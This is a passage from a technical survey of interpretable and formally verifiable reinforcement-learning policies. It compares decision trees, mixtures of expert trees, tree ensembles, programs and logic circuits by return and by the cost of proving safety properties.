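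Vos and Verwer found that decision trees with seven tests (eight leaves) came close to the best unrestricted policy in eight of 13 tasks. In the other five, a shortfall shows a limit of trees this size only where the solver proved that no better tree of that size exists.

Completing the proof is difficult because the program contains variables for every state, and solving time can grow exponentially with the program's size. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) puts OMDT's practical range at 1,000 to 10,000 states. Its method searches for the tree that best improves on the current one, evaluates it, and repeats. Each search branches only on the parts of the tree and calculates the consequences for each state separately. For a model of the FireWire communication protocol, this cut the time for one search from over three hours to 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

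The speed comes with a weaker guarantee. SPOT can find the best tree for each improvement step, but the sequence of steps may not end at the best tree overall. Xiong and colleagues prove that it does if some tree within the size limit is as good as the best unrestricted policy. The proof assumes that such a tree exists, which is the question here.

With a time limit, even an exact method's score can depend more on the search than on what the trees can express. On a model of a wireless network, OMDT's normalised return after an hour was 0.99 at depth 3 but 0.38 at depth 4, although every tree of depth 3 is also allowed at depth 4. On the FireWire model at depth 3, SPOT scored −0.01 alone and 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had produced in five minutes.

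| Method | What it needs | What it can guarantee | A large task it has handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | a good teacher | nothing for trees | HalfCheetah, 17 variables |
| SYMPOL | a simulator | nothing | LunarLander, 8 variables |
| DTPO | a simulator | nothing | noughts and crosses, 27 variables |
| OMDT | all states and transition probabilities | the best tree, if the solver finishes | about 10,000 states |
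| SPOT | all states and transition probabilities | the best tree for each step, if the solver finishes | 7,958 states |

LunarLander is far too large for the exact methods, and the gap there between SYMPOL's trees and the network is 298 points. Six of its eight variables are continuous, and the other two are yes-no signals from the landing legs. Dividing each continuous variable into just ten intervals gives four million states, about 500 times as many as in SPOT's largest task. Finding a tree of the same size that lands safely would show that training was the problem, but proving that no such tree exists would require a much faster search.

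## Mixtures of decision trees

Better training can raise the return on tasks like LunarLander, and so can a slightly richer class of policies that a solver can still handle. Vasic and colleagues designed MoËT (Mixture of Expert Trees) to provide such a class. It divides the state space into a few regions with slanted boundaries and gives each region its own axis-aligned tree. They first described the model in 2019 and published an extended journal version in 2022.

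### A gate and several trees

In a mixture of experts, a component called the gate decides how much each of several models, the experts, counts for a given input. MoËT's experts are decision trees. For a state s, the gate computes one linear score z_j per tree, using one weight for each state variable and a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores of all E trees into positive weights that add up to 1:

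g_j(s) = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_E))

The mixture's probability for action a is the weighted average

P(a | s) = g_1(s)·P_1(a | s) + … + g_E(s)·P_E(a | s)

where P_j(a | s) is the share of action a in the leaf that s reaches in tree j. The policy takes the action with the highest probability.

Two trees get equal weight in states where their scores are equal. Since the scores are linear, these states form a flat boundary that can slant in any direction. In the earlier gridworld experiment, one such boundary replaced a staircase-shaped boundary that grew with the grid.

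### Training the gate and the trees in turn

The best trees depend on the regions, and the best regions depend on the trees, so the training alternates between them. It takes place inside VIPER's loop, at the point where VIPER would fit a single tree to the teacher's actions. The gate starts with random weights, and each round has three steps:

1. For each training state, compute how responsible each tree is for it: h_j = g_j·P_j(a) / (g_1·P_1(a) + … + g_E·P_E(a)), where a is the teacher's action.
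2. Fit every tree again, weighting each state by that tree's responsibility for it.
3. Recompute the responsibilities with the new trees, and adjust the gate by gradient descent so that its weights move towards them.

Suppose the gate gives tree 1 a weight of 0.6 in some state and tree 2 a weight of 0.4. The teacher pushes right, and tree 1 gives that action a probability of 0.2, while tree 2 gives it 0.9. Multiplying each tree's weight by its probability gives 0.12 and 0.36, and dividing these by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Tree 2 gets most of the responsibility because it predicted the action better, even though the gate gave tree 1 more weight.

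The responsibilities change how a tree chooses its tests. Tree-learning programs often use the Gini index, which measures how mixed the actions in a node are:

G = 1 − Σ pₐ²

Here pₐ is the share of action a among the states in the node. The index is 0 if all the states have the same action, and the program looks for the test that lowers it most. Vasic and colleagues add up responsibilities instead of counting states:

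pₐ = (total responsibility for states with action a) / (total responsibility for all states in the node)

A node with two "right" states and two "left" states has an ordinary Gini index of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If tree 2's responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.85 for the "right" states and 0.2 for each "left" state, the weighted share of "right" is 1.6/2 = 0.8 and the index falls to 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. Separating these states now lowers tree 2's index by less, because tree 1 has most of the responsibility for the "left" ones.

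In the third step, each state changes the weights that determine z_j in proportion to h_j − g_j. For the state in the first example, this difference is 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 for tree 2 and −0.35 for tree 1, so the boundary moves and more of the surrounding states go to tree 2.

### The hard version

MoËT's soft version blends all the trees. Its hard version consults only the tree with the largest gate weight, and this is the version that Vasic and colleagues verify. To find that tree, the policy needs only the order of the weights, not their sizes:

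argmax_j exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_E)) = argmax_j exp(z_j) = argmax_j z_j

The denominator is the same for every tree, and a larger score always has a larger exponential, so comparing the scores is enough to select a tree. Tree 1 is selected wherever z_1 ≥ z_2, z_1 ≥ z_3 and so on, which gives E − 1 linear inequalities. The tree then adds its tests of single variables, so Z3 receives only linear constraints. In the soft version, the exponentials determine how much each tree contributes, and in general they cannot be removed.

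The hard mixture is in effect an oblique tree in which all the slanted tests come first, so checking a single decision takes polynomial time. It also avoids the combinations of leaves from different trees that make voting trees hard to verify. With eight trees of 32 leaves each, the hard mixture requires at most 256 linear programs, whereas a vote among the same trees would allow 32⁸ (about a trillion) combinations.

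Vasic and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, which they say need nonlinear arithmetic when translated directly for a solver. That is true of networks with smooth activation functions but not of ReLU networks. The mixture's only advantage over ReLU networks is that the solver has fewer cases to check.

According to Vasic and colleagues, consulting a single tree does not hurt performance, because training tends to give one tree nearly all the weight in each region. Their results mostly support this, but on Acrobot the soft mixtures beat the hard ones on both return and fidelity, the share of states in which the student picks the teacher's action. The soft version also did better at classifying German credit records. It got 68.7% of cases right, while the hard version got 63.8%, about the same as a single tree at 63.7%.

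### Comparing the best models

The 2019 experiments covered CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar, LunarLander and Pong. The journal version added Pendulum with three possible torques. Vasic and colleagues trained single trees with VIPER, raising the depth limit until the results stopped improving, at depth 8 on CartPole, 20 on LunarLander and 30 on Pong. They then compared the best of these trees with the best mixtures.

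Single trees and mixtures all reached the maximum return on CartPole (200) and Pong (21). On LunarLander, the best mixture reached over 260 and the best single tree about 215, compared with 190.9 for their teacher, a deep network.

A student can outperform its teacher because VIPER's loop keeps the student with the highest return, however closely it imitates the teacher. The best LunarLander mixture chose the teacher's action in only 55% of states. The teacher was also weak compared with the 200 points that count as a solution and the 241 that Marton and colleagues' network averaged, so the mixture's score is not evidence that mixtures outperform well-trained networks.

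Such scores are also usually too high, because each is the highest of many noisy averages, and the model with the highest average tends to have been lucky as well as good. Vasic and colleagues averaged each model's returns over 100 episodes (250 for CartPole) and picked the highest score from a large number of models. For LunarLander they trained 10 to 70 single trees at each depth. For the mixtures they list two to eight trees, depths from 0 to 20, seven learning rates, two rates of decay and three training lengths, which allow 6,174 combinations. Suppose the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 100 points, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 10. If someone tests 100 equally good models, the one with the highest average will appear about 25 points better than it is. As *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*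 (2024) explains, this bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of evaluation runs.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to test the winner again on fresh runs. Vasic and colleagues did this, so we can see the size of the effect. The table shows the highest-scoring mixture on each task. Where several models tied, it shows the one with the highest fidelity.

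| Task | Teacher | Highest-scoring mixture | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 2 trees, depth 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | −68.6 | 16 trees, depth 0 | −68.7 | −70.7 |
| MountainCar | −105.3 | 6 trees, depth 1 | −96.8 | −99.8 |
| LunarLander | 190.9 | 7 trees, depth 0 | 261.9 | 248.0 |
| Pong | 21 | 16 trees, depth 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pendulum | −158.1 | 2 trees, depth 12 | −120.3 | −177.0 |

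All four scores that were below the maximum in the first test fell in the second. On MountainCar, the winning mixture dropped behind a single tree of depth 5, which scored −97.5 in the first test and −98.2 in the second. On Pendulum, five mixtures had offered the best combinations of return and fidelity in the first test. In the second, the one with the highest original return came last and the one with the lowest came first. Vasic and colleagues call the Pendulum results inconclusive because returns vary a lot from one evaluation to the next.

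The mixture's advantage on LunarLander looks real, because its second score of 248 is still 33 points above the single tree's first score of about 215, which is itself the best of many. But when Vasic and colleagues retested ten mixtures, those with deep trees dropped more. The six with trees of depth 17 fell from an average of 220 to 188, slightly below the teacher's score, while the four with trees of depth 3 or less fell only from 249 to 244.

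Testing the winner a second time corrects its score, but does not correct for an unequal number of attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that running an algorithm N times and keeping the best result amounts to a different algorithm. This makes sense for an engineer who needs one good policy, but it compares two searches instead of two typical models. The single trees were also at a disadvantage because they came from VIPER, whose trees Vos and Verwer found do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A survey by Saulières repeats that the hard mixture outperforms VIPER, but that is a win over one training method, and better single trees may exist.

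### Mixtures without real trees

A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf that always gives the same answer, so the hard LunarLander mixture with seven such trees contains no tests of single variables. It computes seven linear scores, each tied to one action, and takes the action tied to the highest score. With eight state variables and a constant in each score, the policy consists of 63 weights and seven action labels, and could equally be called a very small neural network.

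This model is good evidence that easily checked policies need not perform badly. It scored 248 in the second test, enough to count as solving the task. Each of its seven regions has at most six flat sides, not counting the limits of the state space, so checking a single decision takes at most seven linear programs. SYMPOL's axis-aligned trees, with about 50 nodes, averaged −57 on the same task. The scores aren't directly comparable, because 248 comes from the best model in a large search and −57 is an average over five training runs. Even so, the model shows that a compact policy can land the craft when its boundaries are allowed to slant.

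In Pong, by contrast, the mixture in the table reached a perfect score with 16 trees of depth up to 21, while Bastani and colleagues reached the same score with a single tree of 769 nodes. The mixture had higher fidelity than the single trees Vasic and colleagues trained, but this did not lead to more points.

### The cost of extra trees

Vasic and colleagues timed Z3 on an ordinary computer as it checked the ten-step CartPole property of Bastani and colleagues on mixtures with different numbers and depths of trees. All the hard mixtures satisfied the property. With two trees, the proof took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds, depending on their depth. With eight trees, it took up to 336 seconds, about 29 times as long as the slowest proof with two.

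The number of trees affected verification time more than their depth did. Each new tree adds an inequality involving all four state variables to every existing region. Making a tree deeper only adds single-variable tests within that tree's region, which are probably easier for the solver. Even with trees of depth 0, two regions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of regions over ten steps, and eight allow 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Z3 can rule out most of these without examining them one by one, so verification time grows much more slowly than the number of sequences.

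These times measure the trade-off within a single architecture, using the same solver and the same property. Adding slanted boundaries makes the policy class more expressive but slows the proofs. On CartPole, only the slowdown is visible, because two trees already achieve the full return. LunarLander is the task where mixtures clearly beat single trees, but Vasic and colleagues did not prove any properties of their LunarLander policies.

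Longer proofs might be harder still. König and colleagues' box-based verifier could not cut boxes exactly along slanted boundaries, so every cut would add to its over-approximation.

### One inequality for CartPole

The hard mixture that Vasic and colleagues present for CartPole has two trees of depth 0, one for each action, so the flat boundary between them alone determines the action. This boundary is the same as in the two-neuron CartPole network. The policy pushes right if u > 0, where u is a weighted sum of all four variables plus a constant.

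The best hard mixtures on CartPole have this form and agree with the teacher in over 99% of states. The teacher's eight neurons could have produced a bent boundary, but training evidently produced one that is almost flat. VIPER's best tree needs a depth of 6 to reach 97% agreement. A smaller tree that Vasic and colleagues print as an example shows how it imitates the slant:

```
ω < −0.033 ?
 ├─ yes: θ < 0.039 ?
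 │        ├─ yes: push left
 │        └─ no:  push right
 └─ no:  θ < −0.037 ?
          ├─ yes: push left
          └─ no:  push right
```

When the pole is swinging left, it has to lean further right before the tree pushes right. The tree's decision boundary is a staircase with one step, which approximates the slanted line.

If one inequality earns the full return, CartPole is a poor test of whether a policy class is expressive enough. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured how easy the task is without any learning by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights for a linear policy and running each for 20 episodes. More than 3% averaged above 195 out of 200, the official threshold for solving this version of the task. At that rate, 100 random guesses include at least one solution about 95% of the time. Oller and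 colleagues call the task trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms.

A recent experiment also suggests this. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of control networks, including one for CartPole, without any training. On four of five tasks, the written networks beat networks trained for 100,000 steps. All the written networks implemented controllers already known from textbooks.

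CartPole remains useful for comparing verifiers, but the mixture's higher fidelity there has no visible benefit, since a three-node tree earns the same return.

### Later mixtures

Two later models build on MoËT, but for classification instead of control. *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) presents the first, MoDT, which is designed for human readers. Its gate can be limited to two input variables, so a person can see all the regions in one plot. Training also replaces the gradient step with a linear regression that predicts the differences h_j − g_j from the inputs.

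With three trees of depth 2, MoDT has at most 21 nodes in its trees. On six of eight datasets, it classified more accurately than single trees of up to depth 4, which can have 31 nodes. On a dataset of faults in steel plates, a single tree needed 39 nodes to match MoDT's training accuracy of 68%. The comparison favours MoDT somewhat, because Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tried 500 settings for it on each dataset but used default settings for the single trees. They averaged over the ten best settings and measured accuracy on separate data, which largely keeps settings that scored well by chance from inflating the result but doesn't remove the advantage of more tuning.

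*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) uses a tree, a linear classifier and a classifier with a quadratic boundary as its experts. On a dataset of states and actions from reinforcement learning, with four inputs and two actions as in CartPole, the gate sent every input to the tree, and accuracy was 93% to 94%, the same as for MoDT. A quadratic expert would also make verification harder, because the solver would again have to handle nonlinear constraints. Neither of these two studies ran a policy in an environment or proved a property of one, whereas *SMOSE* (2024) trains mixtures of shallow experts as policies for continuous control.

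## Other designs between trees and networks

MoËT keeps its trees axis-aligned and uses slanted boundaries to choose among them. Other researchers have changed the tests inside the tree, the actions in its leaves or the number of trees, and some have replaced the tree with a program or a logic circuit. Several present their designs as easy to verify but have not proved any properties of a policy.

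### Tests on differences

INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) builds the kind of tree shown in the earlier Pong example, which tests differences between two variables as well as single variables. It computes the difference between every pair of variables, adds these differences to the data as extra variables, and runs the standard CART algorithm with a trained network as the teacher. It then converts the tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements.

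The list of differences grows quickly with the number of variables. In the Atari game Seaquest, the symbolic state has 172 variables, which give 14,706 differences. The method ran out of memory on the games with the largest states, so Kohler and colleagues removed variables that never change, such as the horizontal position of the paddle in Pong. That left 54 variables and 1,431 differences in Seaquest.

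Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees performed far worse at the sizes that Kohler and colleagues tried. Bastani and colleagues' axis-aligned tree played Pong perfectly, but it had 769 nodes. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, the programs matched their teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. The Walker2d and Hopper robots can fall over, which ends the episode, so a single bad action does more harm.

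A split on the difference between two variables always gives them equal and opposite weights, so its boundary runs at 45 degrees. This suits comparisons between the positions of two objects on a screen, but it suits CartPole less well, because the weights in the two-neuron network's boundary range from 2.18 to 25.33. A tree of differences would still need a staircase of splits to approximate that boundary.

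For the verifier, the restriction to differences is convenient. Every leaf is a list of conditions of the form x − y ≤ c or x ≤ c, and a shortest-path algorithm can decide whether such a list has a solution, without a general linear program. Take these three conditions:

x − y ≤ −2, y − z ≤ 1, z − x ≤ 0

Adding them up gives 0 ≤ −1, so no state satisfies all three. Such a list is contradictory exactly when some closed chain of its conditions adds up to an impossible inequality like this one. Checking one decision therefore still takes little computation, but a verifier that tracks boxes over many steps can no longer cut them exactly.

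Kohler and colleagues write that experts can verify and edit the programs, meaning that a person can read and correct the code, not that a solver has proved a property of it.

### Linear formulas in the leaves

Each leaf of a plain tree holds one fixed action, so the tree can need many leaves to approximate a continuous action such as a torque or a force. Suppose a good controller for Pendulum changes its torque in proportion to the angle, from −2 to 2. A tree with fixed actions needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.1 of the right torque everywhere, because each leaf can cover a torque range of only 0.2. A tree whose leaves contain linear formulas needs only one leaf to represent the same controller.

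*SMOSE*, published in late 2024 by Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, uses such formulas without a tree. A linear router scores M experts, and the expert with the highest score computes the action:

m = the expert for which (Θ·s)_m is largest
action = θ_m · s

Here s is the state, Θ is the router's weights, and θ_m is the weights of expert m. The regions have flat, slanted sides as in MoËT, but each contains one linear controller instead of a tree. The policy is trained without imitating a teacher, using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Two penalties discourage the router from sending every state to the same few experts.

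Vincze and colleagues settled on eight experts after experiments, as a compromise between score and readability. Their controllers are small. For Walker2d, which has 17 inputs and six torques, they report 1,872 parameters, of which 360 are active in any one decision. These totals are consistent with counting a second set of weights for each expert, used for random exploration during training. If they did count those weights, the finished controller needs only 1,008 parameters.

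The controller's average return was 7,310 on HalfCheetah, 4,224 on Walker2d, 3,245 on Ant and 2,816 on Hopper, higher than the other interpretable methods in the comparison on all four tasks. On Swimmer, however, it scored 45, while evolved programs from earlier work reached about 280.

Linear controllers make a single check only slightly harder. One linear program per region is enough, as with MoËT's smallest mixtures, and here it can find the largest torque that a given joint can receive in that region. Linear controllers may even make checks over many steps easier, because they can push harder the further a state is from the target, whereas a fixed action pushes every state in a leaf equally hard. This shrinks the set of states that the verifier has to follow, which is why VIPER's stability proof for CartPole relied on a linear leaf. Both that proof and the ten-step one approximated the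 cart's motion. Bastani and colleagues suggest enclosing the true motion between upper and lower piecewise linear bounds instead, which would keep the problem linear and make the proofs hold for the true motion.

*SMOSE* measures the controllers' return and interprets them, but does not prove that they are safe over many steps. Such a proof would need equations for robots whose feet hit the ground, which are much harder to handle than those of CartPole. To help readers understand the router, Vincze and colleagues also train small decision trees to imitate it. These trees only approximate the router, so a proof about them would not cover the controller itself.

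### Sums of many trees

Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the sum of the earlier ones. It is a leading method for data in tables, and Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2024), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to policies. The model is

F_K(s) = F_0 + ε·h_1(s) + ε·h_2(s) + … + ε·h_(K−1)(s)

where every h is an axis-aligned tree and ε is a small step size. In each round, the agent collects experience with the current sum and calculates how its outputs should change to raise the return. A new tree learns to predict these changes and joins the sum. The earlier trees stay as they are.

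How well boosted policies did against networks depended on the inputs. They did significantly better on MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds whose inputs are categories such as "door" or "key". In a football simulator, they outperformed networks in most scenarios and matched them in the rest. They did worse on most of the Atari games, where the input was the console's raw memory. A byte of memory often means little on its own, and a tree that tests one variable at a time struggles to combine several.

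Verification gets harder as the number of trees grows, and every round of training adds more. Earlier sections described the worst case, in which every combination of leaves needs a separate check. With few state variables, far fewer checks are needed. Suppose 1,000 trees make one test each, spread evenly over four variables. Choosing one leaf per tree gives 2^1000 combinations, but the 250 thresholds per variable divide the state space into only 251⁴ boxes, or about 4 billion. Spreading the same tests over eight variables gives 125 thresholds per variable and 126⁸ boxes, or about 6 × 10^16.

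Early measurements show the same dependence on dimension. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reports that its verifier was practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 on low-dimensional data, but limited on high-dimensional data. The verifier checked single predictions, not policies acting in an environment.

The first method dedicated to proving such policies safe came in 2024, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues. It works as follows:

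1. Choose some conditions on the state, such as "the robot is next to a wall". States that agree on all of the conditions form a group.
2. For every pair of groups and every action, ask a solver whether the policy takes that action in some state of one group and lands in the other. If so, draw an arrow between them.
3. If no chain of arrows leads from a start group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps.
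4. If there is such a chain, check whether a real episode can follow it. If not, add a condition that splits the groups more finely, and repeat.

The policy affects only the solver query in step 2. For tree ensembles, Jain and colleagues ran this query with Veritas, a search program designed for such ensembles. Each action has its own set of trees, whose leaf values add up to a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Veritas searches the region for the state where a given action's score exceeds the best alternative's by the widest margin. It narrows a box of states until the box overlaps only one leaf of each tree. If the widest margin is positive, the policy takes that action somewhere in the region.

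Veritas accepts only boxes as regions, but many of the conditions compare several variables. Jain and colleagues handle these conditions by adding penalty trees. Each tree covers one forbidden combination of values and lowers the chosen action's score there so much that the action cannot score highest. For the condition y − x = 3, with both variables ranging from 0 to 9, seven of the 100 combinations are allowed, so the encoding needs 93 penalty trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, which is tolerable because most conditions involve only a few.

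Jain and colleagues trained their tree ensembles with neural networks as teachers. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. This is better evidence for the advantage of trees than the 2018 Pong timings, because both kinds of policy went through the same procedure and each had a solver designed for it. The advantage depends on specialised software, since Veritas outperformed the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest tasks. The tasks included a logistics problem from Airbus and a small wheeled robot that must not drive into a wall. In all of them, each variable changes by a simple linear rule or within fixed limits, unlike the pole in CartPole.

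A later method avoids the approximate groups. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller write every state as a string of bits and store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, whose rejoining branches let them represent parity compactly. Their program computes all successors of the current set, removes goal states and repeats until it finds no new states. It computes the policy's choices only for states it has reached. On the standard benchmarks, it was faster than predicate abstraction and verified more policies. The result is exact whether it finds the policy safe or unsafe, but the variables must be whole numbers within fixed limits.

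None of this yet covers policies that reinforcement learning builds tree by tree, because the ensembles of Jain and colleagues imitate networks. König and colleagues suggest extending their method from single trees to ensembles but have not yet done so.

### Programs

A program can use richer building blocks than a tree, including procedures that engineers already trust. An early example, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and colleagues, 2018), searched a space of programs and tuned their parameters with a trained network as a guide. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents a successor, ProRL, that needs no network.

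ProRL schedules work in a factory. Every job is a sequence of operations on different machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. The program doesn't pick the next operation itself. It picks one of five rules that factories already use, on the basis of five summary values between 0 and 1. The whole language fits in two lines:

```
program   = rule, or: if condition then program else program
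condition = weighted sum of the five values and a constant > 0
```

A ProRL program is therefore an oblique decision tree whose leaves contain scheduling rules. One that Hu and colleagues print has two tests and three leaves. It begins:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. The other three values measure how uneven the workload is across machines (LD), jobs (JD) and operations (ST).

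Training alternates between two searches. The first makes random changes to the best program so far to produce new structures, and the second sets each structure's weights using Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters with few trials. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 9.1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0% for a network that chose among the same five rules and 6.5% for the best of a group of neural methods that build schedules directly. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL came within 1.0% of the best known schedules, closer than any of these other methods. But Hu and colleagues trained ProRL and the rule-choosing network separately on every problem, so the comparison reflects how well each method searches as much as what it can represent.

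They also prove a theorem that links the depth d of a program to its value:

V*(s) − V^p(s) ≤ (L_V + L_Q)/(1 − γ) · c^d

V* is the expected return of the best possible policy, V^p is that of the best program of depth d, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. L_V and L_Q limit how fast the value of a state and the value of an action, respectively, can change between neighbouring states. Every test must shrink the regions it creates by a factor c < 1.

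The argument resembles the one for fine grids of boxes. After d tests, each region has a diameter of at most c^d. If a region is assigned the action that is best for one of its states, then in every other state of the region that action is worse than the best action by at most (L_V + L_Q)·c^d. The same loss can recur at each later step, and summing over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The theorem's bound is loose for the programs used in practice. Hu and colleagues cap the depth at 4 to keep programs readable, and at that depth, with L_V = L_Q = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 1/2, the bound allows a loss of 12.5, even though the optimal value varies by at most 1 across the state space. The bound drops below 0.1 only at depth 11, where a program can have 2,048 leaves.

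The assumption about c is also strong. Halving a five-dimensional unit cube along four of its axes reduces its diameter only from 2.24 to 1.41, whereas c = 1/2 would require a 16-fold reduction. The theorem thus confirms that deeper programs can be better but doesn't explain why shallow ones do well.

Hu and colleagues describe their programs as easier to verify than networks, but their appendix section "Policy Verification" contains no proof. They sampled 20,000 states, plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data, and observed that states with the same chosen rule lie close together. The plot covers only the sampled states, so it doesn't verify how the programs behave in others.

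Verifying a single choice would be easy. Suppose ST is 0 and at most 10% of the machines are free. The sum in the printed condition is then at least 1.00 − 0.084 − 0.84 = 0.076, whatever the other values are, so the program always chooses the job with the most work remaining. Verifying a property of the finished schedule would be much harder, because the verifier would also have to model the scheduling rules and the factory.

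### Logic circuits

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replace the tree with a circuit of yes-no signals. The circuit computes an action in four stages:

1. It compares each input with 63 fixed thresholds, which gives 63 bits per variable. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, for example, the value 0.3 becomes 1, 1, 0.
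2. A layer of 1,024 lookup tables reads these bits. Each table reads six of them and stores an output of 0 or 1 for all 64 combinations.
3. A second layer of the same kind reads the outputs of the first.
4. For each torque, the circuit counts the ones in a group of outputs, and a final table converts the count into a number.

Training determines the contents of the tables and which bits they read. It has to use approximate gradients, as SYMPOL does, because a bit cannot change gradually.

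The circuit has axis-parallel boundaries, like a plain tree, but can be far smaller than one. One table can compute the parity of six bits. Six such tables, with a seventh to combine them, can compute the parity of 36 bits, for which a tree would need 2^36 leaves. The circuit still approximates slanted boundaries with staircases, whose steps are as fine as the thresholds allow.

The table compares the circuits with ordinary networks that Kresse and Lampert cite as their baseline. Both columns show the median return of ten trained models. The averages from *SMOSE* come from a separate experiment that used the same learning algorithm and number of training steps, so small differences there mean little.

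| Task | *SMOSE* | Logic circuit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,245 | 5,700 | 5,600 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 7,500 | 11,500 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,100 | 2,800 |
| Humanoid | not tested | 6,100 | 6,200 |
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The circuits match the networks on every task except HalfCheetah, where the gap seems to be due to circuit size, because the return rose steadily with the number of tables. A circuit with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per variable reached a return of over 10,300, within the range of the networks' results. With a fixed limit on size, the gap would have looked like a weakness of all such circuits.

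Kresse and Lampert measured return, speed and energy use but did not verify these controllers. They cite *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), which translates similar circuits into Boolean formulas and checks fairness and robustness with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true. The paper tests classifiers and leaves controllers to future work. The translation avoids arithmetic, but deciding whether a circuit can produce a given output is NP-complete in general, so these circuits lack the guarantee of efficient verification that trees have.

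Kresse and colleagues used a different approach to prove their repaired cruise-control circuits safe for an unlimited time. A circuit gives the same action throughout each cell between thresholds, so they can split the set of reachable states along the cell boundaries and run the circuit once for each cell. The circuit's complexity therefore hardly affects how hard it is to verify.

The hardest task Kresse and colleagues tested was steering a spacecraft to a docking point without entering an unsafe state. In a 2025 competition for verifying neural controllers, no entry had certified the benchmark's full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set and followed it for more than 850 steps, until every state had reached the goal. They proved all three of their circuits safe, in 15 to 65 minutes each, including repairs. One circuit needed no repair. Another had failed from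 about a quarter of sampled starting states, and its repair changed 3,309 cells. The final circuits earned rewards between 2.99 and 3.07, compared with 3.10 for the competition's network, so on this task a restricted class of policies could be proved safe with very little loss of reward.

The number of cells is the obstacle to applying this to walking robots. A set that straddles one threshold in each of HalfCheetah's 17 variables touches 2^17 = 131,072 cells. The Humanoid circuits use 275 variables on average, which would give about 6 × 10^82 cells. As a result, the circuits that match networks on the hardest tasks don't have proofs.

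### Boundaries, encodings and proofs compared

All the designs for which the literature above reports no proof have slanted boundaries. A solver can handle these boundaries for one decision, but they make boxes imprecise over many steps. The most demanding proofs are for policies with axis-parallel boundaries.

| Class | Boundaries it can draw | Encoding for the verifier | Largest task with a reported proof |
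|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | sides of boxes | boxes, cut exactly at the leaves | quadrotor with 6 variables, 30 decisions (Schilling and colleagues); MountainCarContinuous, 200 steps (König and colleagues) |
| MoËT, hard version | slanted between trees, axis-parallel within | linear constraints | CartPole, 10 steps |
| INTERPRETER | axis-parallel and 45 degrees | linear constraints on single variables and differences | none reported |
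| Tree with linear leaves | those of the tree; the action varies within a leaf | linear constraints, or polynomials for stability | CartPole, coming to rest from nearby states (Bastani and colleagues) |
| *SMOSE* | slanted, between eight linear controllers | linear constraints | none reported |
| Tree ensemble | sides of very many boxes | box search with Veritas, or binary decision diagrams | planning and robot-navigation benchmarks (Jain and colleagues) |
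| ProRL program | slanted | linear constraints, plus the scheduling rules | none reported |
| Logic circuit | sides of cells in a fine grid | Boolean formula, or one evaluation per cell | spacecraft docking, over 850 steps (Kresse and colleagues) |

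## The measured cost in performance

Most papers on verifiable policies compare one new design with a few alternatives on a few tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much lower the return of such policies is in general. The broadest comparison is a 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, who trained about 40,000 simple policies from four families and tested them all the same way.

### Four families, one procedure

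Kohler and colleagues trained simpler student policies to imitate deep networks from a public collection of trained models. The students were linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes and the networks had 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 neurons.

The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems such as CartPole and LunarLander, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games with symbolic states. About 35,000 of the students came from classic control, 5,000 from the robots and 400 from Atari, so there is less evidence about the harder tasks.

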